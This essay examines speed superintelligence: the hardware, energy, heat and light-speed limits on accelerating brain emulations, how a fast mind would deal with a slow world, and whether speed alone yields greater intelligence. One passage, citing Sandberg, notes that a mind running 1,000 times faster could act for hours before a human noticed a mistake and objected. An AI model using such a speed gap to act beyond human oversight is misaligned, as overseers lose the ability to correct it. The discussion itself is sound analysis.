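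This is a problem for the common assumption that the cost of running a fast mind rises in proportion to its speed over a wide range. The economist Robin Hanson assumes this in *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy of brain emulations that typically run about 1,000 times faster than people, and Shulman and Bostrom assume much the same. The assumption has some basis, since a brain does a huge number of things in parallel and engineers can divide this work among many processors. But once every neuron and synapse has its own circuit, as on an analog chip, the work can't be divided further, and only faster circuits can raise k. In the cortical model, communication stopped the speed gains long before that point.

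Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that tick two billion times a second. The hardware is ten million times faster by this measure, but an emulation wouldn't necessarily be. Schöfmann and colleagues used processors that tick 1.85 billion times a second, and each 0.1 ms step of their simulation took about 8,000 ticks, partly because each core handled 13 neurons and all their synapses.

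Neuroscientists would like to reach k = 100, which leaves 1 µs for each step. Senk and colleagues note that a message between two computers takes about 5 µs on an older high-speed network and 0.5 µs on a modern one. A graphics card needs at least 2.5 µs to start each part of a program, and one widely used simulator starts four parts in every step. Those starts alone take at least 10 µs, which limits the simulator to about k = 10 however fast the card calculates.

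Faster arithmetic won't remove these delays. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, that amounts to factors of about 59,000, 110 and 29. These limits apply to current computer designs, but a machine that stores each synapse's strength where it is used can avoid much of this data movement.

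### Power and heat

A human brain uses about 20 watts. If each event in it uses the same energy at any speed, running it at k = 1,000 takes 20 kilowatts, because the same events happen in a thousandth of the time. A year of brain activity still uses about 175 kilowatt-hours, but in 8.8 hours.

Without cooling, 20 kW would heat a 1.4-kilogram brain by about 4 °C per second, which would quickly kill living tissue. A machine of the same size could be cooled with about 14 litres of water a minute, if the water warmed by 20 °C on its way through. At k = 1,000,000, the power is 20 megawatts, and the same method would need 240 litres a second to flow through a volume of about 1.2 litres. A sphere that size would have to give off almost six times as much heat per square centimetre as the Sun's surface.

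Present chips use far more energy per synaptic event than brain tissue does. Senk and colleagues put the energy of a biological synaptic event at 19 to 760 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a nanojoule). The 13 nanojoules in the 2026 record are 17,000 to 690,000 times as much. If the power for a whole brain rises in the same proportion, an emulation on such hardware would need 0.35 to 14 megawatts at k = 1, and 0.35 to 14 gigawatts at k = 1,000. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.

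Analog hardware doesn't yet do much better. Senk and colleagues give an upper bound of 12 nanojoules for the BrainScaleS wafer, which uses an old manufacturing process. Components outside the neuron circuits may use much of the energy. Ilmberger and Schemmel report that in the multi-chip version of BrainScaleS-2, the digital boards attached to the chips use more than ten times as much power as the chips.

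Energy per event can fall as machines get faster. Between the 2018 run on 12 computers and the 2026 record, speed rose 56-fold while energy per event fell about 750-fold. Total power therefore fell from about 3.9 kW to 0.3 kW, although the second figure leaves out the computer that controls the processors. Another drop of the same size in energy per event would still leave chips at least 20 times less efficient than tissue.

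### The speed of light

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second. In a copy of the brain that has the same size but runs k times faster, these signals have to travel k times as fast. They can't outrun light, so if v is the speed in the nerve fibre and c the speed of light,

k ≤ c/v = 300,000,000/100 = 3,000,000

The size of the brain doesn't appear in the formula because it is the same for both. Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in empty space, which lowers the limit to two million.

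A copy that went slightly over the limit wouldn't stop working at once. Only the fastest long-distance signals would start to arrive late compared with everything else. Thin nerve fibres without myelin carry signals at about 1 metre per second, so signals travelling at the speed of light could replace theirs up to a speed-up of k = 300,000,000.

Going faster would require shrinking the brain. A copy one tenth as wide could reach k = 30,000,000, but shrinking makes cooling much harder. Power rises in proportion to k. If the width has to shrink by a factor of k, the surface area shrinks by a factor of k², so the heat per square centimetre rises with k³. Even without shrinking, a brain-sized machine at k = 1,000,000 would have to shed more heat per square centimetre than the Sun does. Heat would therefore limit the speed-up well before the speed of light did, unless each event used far less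 energy than it does in tissue.

### Bounds that hold for any computer

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

k_B · T · ln 2

As before, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and T is now the temperature of the surroundings. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the order this creates must be offset by disorder elsewhere, in the form of heat. At room temperature, the minimum heat released is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A synaptic event in tissue uses at least six million times as much energy, and one on the Graphcore processors uses more than four trillion times as much.

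The bound applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which never erases any, could in principle use less energy per operation, but it would have to work slowly. In typical designs the heat per operation grows in proportion to speed, so the power would grow with k² instead of k.

If an emulation erases 10¹⁸ bits for each second of brain activity, Landauer's bound sets a minimum power of only about 3 watts at 1,000 times normal speed (k = 1,000). If it erases 10³⁰ bits, matching the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, the minimum is about 3 gigawatts even at normal speed (k = 1). So Landauer's bound could matter if a mind depended on very fine molecular detail. For less detailed emulations, the inefficiency of real hardware matters at much lower speeds than the bound does.

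Another bound concerns time. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a quantum system needs at least

t = h/(4E)

to change from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. h is Planck's constant, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. For the energy that one electron gains from one volt, t is about one femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. A 1 ms spike that took one femtosecond would correspond to k = 10¹².

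Seth Lloyd used this bound in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) to calculate how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run. If all its mass became energy available for computing, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ changes of state per second. If each operation took one change of state, an emulation at the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range could run at k = 5 × 10²⁰. But the computer would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. In an ordinary chip, nearly all the energy remains in the mass of its atoms and isn't used for computing. An emulation made of solid parts would melt long before it came near Lloyd's figure.

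Lloyd's computer could also hold about 10³¹ bits, each changing more than 10¹⁹ times a second. Each bit would change billions of times in the time light takes to cross the computer, which is about ten centimetres wide. Its parts would therefore have to work mostly on their own, and they probably could not make up one mind.

### How large can one fast mind be?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates how large a system can be if a signal must travel between any two parts and back within 10 ms. With nerve fibres that carry signals at 120 metres per second, the limit is 0.11 cubic metres, a sphere about 60 centimetres wide. For electronics he gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, a sphere about 1,050 kilometres wide, or about the size of a dwarf planet. This implies signals travelling at 70% of the speed of light.

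But the dwarf planet has to run at k = 1. At k = 1,000, 10 ms of brain activity lasts 10 µs, and the sphere can be only about one kilometre wide. A thousandfold speed-up cuts the maximum width by a factor of 1,000 and the maximum volume by a factor of a billion.

The 10 ms limit is also open to question. Signals between distant parts of a human brain can take 10 ms or more in one direction, yet each person still has one mind. The table shows how much the result changes with the delay we allow. Its figures are for signals that travel in a straight line through optical fibre and lose no time in switches.

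| One-way delay allowed, in brain activity | Greatest width at k = 1 | At k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms (one step of the cortical model) | 20 km | 20 m | 2 cm |
| 10 ms (a typical delay between distant brain areas) | 2,000 km | 2 km | 2 m |
| 200 ms (roughly when a conscious broadcast begins in global workspace theory) | 40,000 km | 40 km | 40 m |

Zanichelli and colleagues mention a simplified human-scale model that used 14,000 graphics processors. Suppose such a cluster fills a hall 100 metres wide. If signals between distant brain areas can take 10 ms of simulated time, the hall's width limits k to 20,000. But if every processor has to receive data from all the others after each 0.1 ms step, the limit is 200. Programmers could avoid the lower limit by placing neighbouring neurons on neighbouring processors and letting distant processors exchange spikes less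 often.

The delays in a human brain show what a copy of it needs, but a mind designed to be large has no original for comparison.

In an essay on "Jupiter brains" (1999), Sandberg describes an imaginary computer called Zeus, a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres wide. Light takes 60 ms to cross it. If its parts thought at k = 1,000, a message from one side would reach the other after a minute of thinking, and a reply would take another minute. The two sides could share memories and agree on plans, but neither could know what the other was thinking at that moment, so they would be much less closely connected than the two halves of a brain.

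Zeus could still count as one mind because its parts share goals and, eventually, memories, but by that standard a close-knit team of people might too. If unity instead requires all the parts to contribute to the same experience, they must be able to influence one another before it ends. A large mind could meet this requirement by having experiences that last longer by the clock. Its small parts might still calculate at k = 1,000 while the whole mind had experiences at a human pace or slower.

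## How can a fast mind deal with a slow world?

Even if engineers could build a mind that ran at k = 1,000, most of the world would keep its old pace. Suppose someone needs 0.2 seconds to decide to catch a falling cup and 0.5 seconds to reach for it, so the reach takes 2.5 times as long as the decision. If only the mind speeds up to k = 1,000, the decision takes 0.2 milliseconds but the reach still takes 0.5 seconds, which is 2,500 times as long. Every other ratio of a duration in the world to a duration in the mind also grows a thousandfold.

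If a mind speeds up 1,000 times and its world doesn't, the ratios inside the mind can all stay the same, but the mind and its world together are no longer physically similar to the originals. They are similar to an ordinary mind in a world that runs 1,000 times slower, so we can get some idea of the speed-up by imagining that everything around us slowed down.

### A cup that takes seven minutes to fall

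A cup that slips off a table 80 centimetres high lands after 0.4 seconds. At k = 1,000, that is 6 minutes 40 seconds of brain activity. A normal conversational pause of 200 milliseconds between speakers lasts 3 minutes 20 seconds.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a similar example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes that at k = 10,000, you could watch a friend's teacup fall "over the course of several hours" while you read a couple of papers and took a nap. But a fall from table height would seem to last only about 67 minutes, and a three-hour fall would require a drop of almost six metres.

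At k = 1,000, the cup would hardly seem to move. The slowest motion people can see against something stationary is about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) per second. Seen from two metres away, the cup would move more slowly than this for about the first minute of brain activity. Even just before landing, it would seem slower than the tip of the second hand on a wall clock. The cup never moves more than 4 millimetres within a specious present of one second, so the mind would have to follow most of the fall from memory, as with the slow melody.

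A well-lit room would also look about as dim as a moonlit night, because an eye that gathers light for a thousandth of the usual time collects a thousandth of the light.

Speech would be harder still. As with the melody, a device would have to raise the pitch a thousandfold to make it audible, and the timing would still be wrong. The main difference between "b" and "p" in English is how soon the voice starts after the lips open, and a difference of 40 milliseconds would become 40 seconds. Oded Ghitza and Steven Greenberg showed in 2009 that the pace of speech matters even at much smaller changes in speed. Their listeners misheard more than half the words in speech played at three times its normal speed, but understood much more when short silences restored a normal syllable rate.

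The mind's own body would also respond late. People often scald themselves in an unfamiliar shower because they turn the tap further before the first turn has taken effect. A mind that expected its hand to move within a tenth of a second would have to wait through 100 seconds of brain activity, and could send many more commands in the meantime.

### The owl that turns too slowly

BrainScaleS-2 has a mild version of this problem when it controls a real motor. In *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*, Stradmann, Schemmel and colleagues (2026) connected the chip to two microphones and a motor that turns a model owl towards sudden noises, such as a clap.

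The microphones are 51 millimetres apart, so a clap from one side reaches the nearer one up to 149 microseconds before the other. Each microphone sends a signal along its own chain of neurons, and the two chains run in opposite directions. Neurons between the chains respond when signals from both sides arrive together. Where the signals meet depends on which one started first and by how much. A processor on the chip checks which of these neurons have fired and sets the motor accordingly.

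| | Clock time | Brain activity at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant of a neuron | 15 µs | 15 ms |
| Delay at each link in a chain | 3.8 µs | 3.8 ms |
| Greatest difference between the microphones | 149 µs | 149 ms |
| One check by the processor | 55 µs | 55 ms |
| From the sound to the output signal | 0.5 ms | 0.5 s |
| Pause after each detection | 200 ms | 3 min 20 s |

The acceleration helps with hearing. When a sound moves one degree to the side, the difference in arrival time at a person's ears changes by only about 9 microseconds. Neurons that respond over milliseconds can't easily detect this without special mechanisms, but for the accelerated chip, the change is equivalent to 9 milliseconds. So some events that we miss would happen at a convenient pace for a fast mind.

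Responding takes much longer than working out where to look. After each detection, the processor pauses for 200 milliseconds so that activity from the last sound can die away. A mind that depended on this readout would get no information about new sounds for over three minutes of its own time. Stradmann and colleagues report that the motor's speed accounts for most of the time the owl takes to turn. If the motor needs 0.2 seconds, which is typical for a small motor of this kind, the chip computes where to look in half a second of its own time, and the head takes over three minutes more to get there.

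### A world that keeps up

The network that learned to play *Pong* on an earlier version of the chip never had to wait like this, because its world was a simulation on the same chip. Wunderlich and colleagues report that each round of the game takes about 0.4 milliseconds. The network spends 0.22 milliseconds responding to the ball's position, and the processor then uses the other 0.18 to adjust the synapses and move the ball and paddle. At k = 1,000, a round lasts 0.4 seconds in the network's own time. The ball doesn't move until the network has responded, so the network can't respond too late.

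A mind sped up as a whole could live in a virtual world sped up by the same amount. Its surroundings would then seem to move at a normal pace. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to live and work in virtual reality.

Simulating a world fast enough for a sped-up mind takes a lot of computing power. For a mind running 1,000 times faster, a video game that normally produces 60 pictures a second would have to produce 60,000, and its physics would have to speed up just as much. Wunderlich and colleagues note that the processor on their chip limits how complex a world it can simulate, although a separate computer could take over the job. Stradmann and Schemmel (2024), in *Closing the loop*, describe the same trade-off in robotics. A simulated world usually has to be small or crude to run fast enough, whereas the real world is fully detailed but forces the robot's nervous system to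 keep to its pace. A virtual world also doesn't help a fast mind talk to someone outside it.

### Slowing down for a conversation

An emulation running at k = 1,000 goes through almost a week of brain activity during a ten-minute conversation with an ordinary person. If it slows to k = 1, the conversation takes ten minutes for both of them, but its friends who stay at k = 1,000 live through almost a week without it.

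Slowing down saves money, but only up to a point. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a slower emulation needs less computing power but about the same amount of memory to store its brain. Suppose storing a mind costs as much as running it at k = 1. Slowing it from k = 1,000 to k = 1 cuts the total cost from 1,001 units to 2. Slowing it another thousandfold cuts the cost only to about 1.

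Pausing is another way to avoid boredom. A digital emulation could stop until the other person has finished a sentence, with no brain activity during the wait. Analog chips like BrainScaleS-2 can't be paused this way. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that emulations could change speed by moving to different hardware, though the switch might be expensive. When two emulations with different speeds meet, the slower one could speed up instead of the faster one slowing down. An ordinary person can't speed up, so Hanson expects emulations that often talk to people to run at nearly human speed.

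Designers of chips for robots often match the chip's speed to the world's from the start. According to *The importance of space and time in neuromorphic cognitive agents* (2019), circuits that process speech, gestures or a robot's movements should have time constants of 5 to 500 milliseconds, much like those of real neurons and synapses. Such slow circuits lose the benefit of a faster mind, and they can be difficult to build because they need large capacitors and very small currents.

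### Smaller bodies

A shorter arm can swing back and forth faster, so Hanson expects fast emulations to use small bodies, about a millimetre tall at k = 1,000. (Wescott, in a profile of him, gives the height as two millimetres.) If a body is 1,000 times smaller and makes each movement in a thousandth of the time, its limbs move at the same speed in metres per second as ours, and to the mind they seem to respond normally.

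Like a model ship, however, the small body matches some ratios and not others. Gravity stays the same, and the time an object takes to fall is proportional to the square root of the height. A cup that falls 0.8 millimetres therefore takes about 13 milliseconds to land, which is 13 seconds to the sped-up mind. To that mind, gravity seems 1,000 times weaker than it does to us. Air resistance matters more, because the Reynolds number is 1,000 times lower, and Hanson notes that winds would seem stronger.

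A millimetre-tall body also couldn't contain its own brain. At k = 1,000, even a machine as efficient as the human brain would use 20 kilowatts, so the brain would have to control the body from a distance. The body would respond in time for its owner, but it couldn't pick up a full-sized cup or use most other things people have made.

Even purpose-built robots can be too slow. The Heidelberg group built a light robot, the PlayPen, in which BrainScaleS-2 controls two motors that move an optical sensor across a screen. Pehle and colleagues report that its fastest controlled back-and-forth movements took about 10 milliseconds, and say that the chip can control it only "in slow motion". A person can wag a finger about five times a second, which at k = 1,000 is equivalent to one movement every 0.2 milliseconds, 50 times faster than the robot. Pehle and colleagues suggest instead using tiny vehicles,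 or mirrors that steer laser light.

Spinning motors are more promising because their electrical parts have to switch quickly. Stradmann and Schemmel used six neurons on the chip to control the currents in a small motor. A motor that turns 10,000 times a minute is fast enough to be useful, and the neurons can still control it because each turn takes 6 milliseconds, or six seconds of brain activity at k = 1,000.

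### Recordings and helpers

A fast mind could also let a device record the slow world and play it back faster, as time-lapse film does for a growing plant. It would then hear a three-second sentence in 3 milliseconds, at what seemed a normal speed. But it would have to wait for the speaker to finish before it started listening, which would take 50 minutes of its own brain activity, so it couldn't interrupt or ask the speaker to repeat a word.

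Another option is to build slow processes into the mind itself. Liu (2019), in *Harnessing Slow Dynamics in Neuromorphic Computation*, calls the problem a "timescale mismatch" and improves a network's performance on real-time signals by slowing its activity. *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020) describes a chip that was too fast for the electrical signals of a heartbeat. The researchers worked around this by using slow patterns that the chip's fast neurons produced together. An ordinary brain also has slow processes, but adding more would change the relative speeds of the mind's processes, which a uniform speed-up is supposed to preserve.

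The mind could also delegate by giving a slower controller a goal, such as "pick up the cup", and letting it handle the details. A copy of the mind running at k = 1 could deal with the mind's human friends and send back summaries. But delegating more leaves the fast mind with less control over what happens. An hour of a helper's work lasts almost six weeks for the fast mind, which may want something else by then.

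People who delegate to a fast mind have the opposite problem. Sandberg (2018) warns that computation can outpace both control (a "cybernetic gap") and the human world (an "ethical gap"), and that ethical gaps make it harder to set the right goals. If a person takes ten seconds to notice a mistake and object, a mind at k = 1,000 has had almost three subjective hours to act on it.

### How far apart can two fast minds talk?

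Two minds at the same speed can talk normally if they are close enough together. If they can tolerate a delay of T seconds of brain activity between sending a signal and getting one back, the greatest distance between them is

d = c · T/(2k)

where c is the speed of light. The 2 is there because the signal has to travel both ways. For a delay of 100 milliseconds, d is 15,000 kilometres at k = 1, 15 kilometres at k = 1,000, and 15 metres at k = 1,000,000. Hanson also gives 15 kilometres for k = 1,000, on the assumption that a virtual meeting works well if the delay is shorter than people's reaction times. In optical fibre, where light is slower, the distances shrink by a third.

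The 100-millisecond limit isn't strict. Telephone engineers aim for a delay of at most 150 milliseconds each way, which would allow two minds running at k = 1,000 to be 45 kilometres apart. But a direct round trip between London and New York at the speed of light takes about 37 milliseconds, or 37 seconds of brain activity at that speedup. The two minds could still exchange messages, though it would feel more like writing letters than talking.

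Electronics also adds delay. Stradmann and Schemmel measured about 1.2 microseconds for a spike to leave BrainScaleS-2, pass through their interface and return. This is negligible at k = 1,000, but at k = 1,000,000 it would correspond to 1.2 seconds, 12 times the delay we allowed, even if the two minds were in the same room.

Visiting in person takes far longer. Driving 15 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour takes 18 minutes, or twelve and a half days of brain activity at k = 1,000. An emulation would do better to send a copy of its data or stay where it is. Hanson expects slow transport to lead fast emulations to buy most things locally and to discourage them from space travel.

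### Does perception need a body that keeps time?

Enactivists think the mismatch could damage the mind itself, not just inconvenience it as we have assumed so far. They hold that a living creature perceives with its whole body, not with its brain alone. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued in 2001 that seeing depends on mastering how sensations change as we move. When we turn our heads to the left, for example, the scene shifts to the right at once. Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020) make a related point in *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture*, writing that the exchange between brain, body and environment appears "inseparably linked" to how biological brains work.

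If a mind is sped up alone and keeps an ordinary body, this knowledge no longer applies. During a half-second turn of the head, the brain goes through as much activity as it used to in more than eight minutes, and the mind never experiences the start and end of the movement together. An enactivist could conclude that the mind can no longer see, even though its eyes and brain work as before.

People can adapt to a short delay between acting and seeing the result. Douglas Cunningham and colleagues had people steer a simulated plane around obstacles while the picture lagged about 0.2 seconds behind their movements. They did badly at first, improved with practice, and got worse again when the lag was removed, which suggests that they had adapted to it. But that lag still fits within the specious present, unlike one of eight minutes. Engineers who drive Mars rovers also wait minutes for signals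 to travel there and back. They manage by planning each step in advance, and probably don't feel that the rover is their own body.

According to *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, nerve signals take about 50 times as long to reach their destination in an elephant as in a shrew. An elephant also takes longer over each step, so the delays differ less as a fraction of step time. Both animals get around well, but each grew up with its own timing.

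A virtual body is a better reply because it restores the timing, so the mind doesn't have to relearn it. If the virtual head turns 1,000 times faster and the scene shifts with it, what the mind has learned still applies. An enactivist who cares about the relation between movement and sensation has no reason to object to the speed. Some enactivists think a mind needs a living body that maintains itself and would reject a virtual one, but they would also reject it at normal speed (k = 1).

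Dreams suggest that experience can also continue for a while without the right timing, since dreamers see and move while their bodies lie still. Enactivists can answer that dreamers draw on what they mastered when awake. But then an emulation that had lived at k = 1 could do the same, at least until it forgot what it had learned.

The extended-mind view raises a different problem. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory, partly because he can easily consult it whenever he needs to. If looking something up takes five seconds, a brain running at k = 1,000 would go through 83 minutes of normal activity in that time, and the notebook would hardly count as memory. On this view, a lone speed-up removes part of a mind even if it leaves the brain unchanged.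 Copying the notebook into fast computer memory would restore the missing part.

### Years without company

If an emulation runs at k = 1,000 while its friends stay at k = 1, it spends most of its life waiting for them. It experiences 11 months while they sleep for eight hours, and five and a half years over a weekend.

Isolation changes people much sooner than that. In the 1950s, Donald Hebb's group at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room with little to see, hear or touch. Most gave up within a few days, and many saw things that weren't there. Three days of brain activity at k = 1,000 take less than five minutes, so a mind left without input could be in distress by the time its operator returned from a short break.

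A fast mind with books, a virtual world and company at its own speed would avoid the worst of this, but it would still change. At k = 1,000, its friends at normal speed would find it five years older on Monday than on Friday, perhaps with new interests and only a vague memory of their last conversation. Hanson expects emulations to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones after a few centuries of experience, and at this speed three centuries pass in less than four months.

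An emulation at k = 1 would change in the same way if it spent five years alone or received all its inputs 1,000 times too slowly, so these changes would not be due to speed as such. The fast emulation would change this much over a weekend, before anyone outside had much time to notice.

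## Does speed alone make a mind superintelligent?

An emulation that lives through five and a half years in a weekend can also do a lot of work in that time. *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom as writing that an emulation at k = 10,000 could finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that one at k = 1,000,000 could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right if the work consists entirely of thinking and an ordinary mind could do it given enough time.

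### Fast, many or better

Besides speed superintelligence, Bostrom distinguishes two other kinds. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*.

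A thousand people have as much thinking time per hour as one emulation at k = 1,000, but they can't always use it as well. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, notes that a group has to divide the task into parts and spend time communicating. Someone sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. Groups have the advantage of varied knowledge, but according to the post, one fast system could try varied approaches in turn. This is easier for a machine than for a person, since hardware that runs one emulation at k = 1,000 could instead run 1,000 different emulated people in turn, each for a millisecond of every second.

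More thinking may also bring diminishing returns. In the comments on the post, Phil Goetz says he counted significant advances using four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames the way science is organised, because researchers can't keep up with one another's work. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. If Goetz is right, a single fast mind would avoid much of the problem, but if the remaining discoveries are harder, it would face the same decline. His counts are informal and don't settle which explanation is correct.

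Whether speed counts as intelligence depends on the definition. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts Eliezer Yudkowsky's, which divides an agent's power to get what it wants, across many domains, by the resources it uses. A sped-up emulation saves time, but each thought takes as many operations as before. It is therefore more intelligent than its slower self by this definition only if clock time counts as a resource.

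### A thousand years of dog life

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed. At k = 1,000, it would live a thousand years in one year. He asks whether those thousand years would "add up to any human insight" and clearly expects that they would not. He calls a fast mind of human ability "weakly superhuman" and thinks "strong superhumanity" would take more than a higher clock speed.

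Comparisons between living animals suggest that speed alone doesn't make a mind superintelligent. Most brain rhythms have nearly the same frequency in all mammals, so faster brains don't explain why humans can do algebra and other mammals can't. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced by AI Impacts, Bostrom attributes the intelligence gap between humans and other apes to minor changes in brain volume and wiring.

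But the gap between us and a better mind may not be like the gap between dogs and us. A person can follow written instructions and, with enough paper and time, carry out any computation that a computer can. If a better mind is a computation, a fast enough person could work through its program by hand, as in Searle's Chinese room but faster. If a second of the better mind's thinking takes 10¹⁵ operations, as in the earlier example, the person would keep up with it at k = 10¹⁵.

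In principle, a fast ordinary mind can solve any problem that a better mind can solve by computation, but in practice it would first need the better mind's program. It might also understand its own solution no better than the man in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese.

Without the program, a sped-up mind that can recognise a correct proof could still find one by trying every possible string of letters, though a better mind would have some idea of where to look. Each extra letter multiplies the number of strings by 26, so a thousandfold speed-up only lets the search cover strings about two letters longer in the same time.

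### Memory, boredom and mistakes

People can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once, and speeding up a brain doesn't change that. Written notes help when a problem can be taken a few items at a time, but they help less when someone has to see how twenty things fit together before knowing which to write down.

Vinge expects a fast mind of human ability to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He thinks that after a few thousand years, any mind whose capacity doesn't grow would resemble a "repeating tape loop". At k = 1,000,000, a mind would live through three thousand years in about 26 hours of outside time. An operator could avoid the repetition by restarting the emulation from a saved copy every few decades and giving it notes from the previous run. But each copy would have to study the notes before it could add to them, and none could master more than one person can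 learn in a career.

Mistakes accumulate too. If each step of an argument has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an argument of 1,000 steps is entirely correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 steps only about once in 22,000 attempts. A fast mind has time to check its work, and if checking catches 99% of the mistakes, the 10,000 steps are all correct about 90% of the time. This assumes that the checking is independent of the original reasoning. But someone who made a mistake because of a misconception will probably miss it however often they reread their work.

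### The steps that don't speed up

Suppose thinking makes up a share p of the time a task takes. If only the thinking speeds up, that share shrinks to p/k and the remaining 1 − p stays as it was. The whole task then goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Speeding up a mind shortens only the part of a task spent thinking. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. A mind running 1,000 times faster finishes a task about 10 times faster if thinking took up 90% of the original time, and about 91 times faster if it took up 99%. However fast the mind runs, the task can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the original time spent thinking.

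The durations in the table are illustrative.

| Task | Thinking | Everything else | p | Total speed-up at k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 1,998 hours | 2 hours of fetching papers | 0.999 | 500 | 999 |
| Software project | 900 hours | 100 hours of trials with users | 0.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Drug trial | 6 months | 24 months of treating and observing patients | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

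At k = 1,000, a year's work on the theorem takes four hours. But if mathematicians working at ordinary speed then spend 200 hours checking the proof, the total speed-up falls from 500 to about 11. Writing the proof in a formal language that a computer can check would avoid most of this delay.

For the drug trial, raising k from 1,000 to 1,000,000 saves a little over four hours, while halving the 24 months would save a year. So whether thinking can shorten the waiting matters much more than how fast the thinking is.

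### Can thinking replace waiting?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because much of the data needed doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Kelly accepts that we can run a simulated cell faster than a real one, but says that testing the simulation against real cells still takes calendar time.

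He argues against the idea of instant discovery, such as a scenario in which an AI works out within hours how proteins fold, orders some by post and has self-assembling nanotechnology two days later. He does not deny that AI will speed up science.

Vinge would reply that thinking has already replaced some of the waiting for real-world results. Natural selection works through trials in the world, but people can try out possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expects faster simulations to bring another change of this kind.

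Better planning can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds works and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 months on average. If researchers can test mixtures, each test can rule out half of the remaining compounds, so ten months are enough. With the money and equipment to run all 1,000 tests at once, they need only one month, but they can't finish sooner because planning doesn't shorten the test.

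Protein folding has since provided evidence for both sides. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months. But it had learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that biologists had worked out by experiment over five decades.

Vaccine development shows that organisation can matter more than thinking speed. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. A faster designer could have saved two days at most. Earlier vaccines had usually taken years, and much of the time saved came from overlapping the stages of testing and from manufacturing doses before the results were in.

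In *The Age of Em*, Hanson guesses that an economy of emulations would double in size about every month, compared with about every 15 years for ours. That is 180 times as fast, although his typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed (k = 1,000). The growth would also come largely from the ease of copying workers, not from their speed. To an emulation at k = 1,000, a month would feel like 83 years, so its economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours does to us.

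### A test with today's AI

Language models differ from people in ability as well as speed, so we can't infer from them what a fast emulation would achieve. But they do make part of a job much faster while leaving other parts to people, which is the situation the formula describes.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three of the study's generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

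| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and launching apps. They also found that new apps had become more common overall across four large app marketplaces, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

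If we treat the 17.3 as k and the 1.3 as the total speed-up, the formula gives p ≈ 0.25. Writing code would then be about a quarter of the work behind a release, and even instant coding would raise releases by only about a third. This estimate is crude, because an AI tool may write more lines than a person would for the same job. The study also could measure quality only indirectly, and it missed most of the software that companies write for their own use. It could not show whether people ignored the new apps because the apps were poor or because people hadn't found them yet.

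### From a faster mind to a better one

A speed superintelligence might use its time to build a quality superintelligence. Bostrom thinks any of his three kinds could eventually create the others. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he says they differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach". If so, speed alone might be enough, unless research on minds has slow steps that hold it up.

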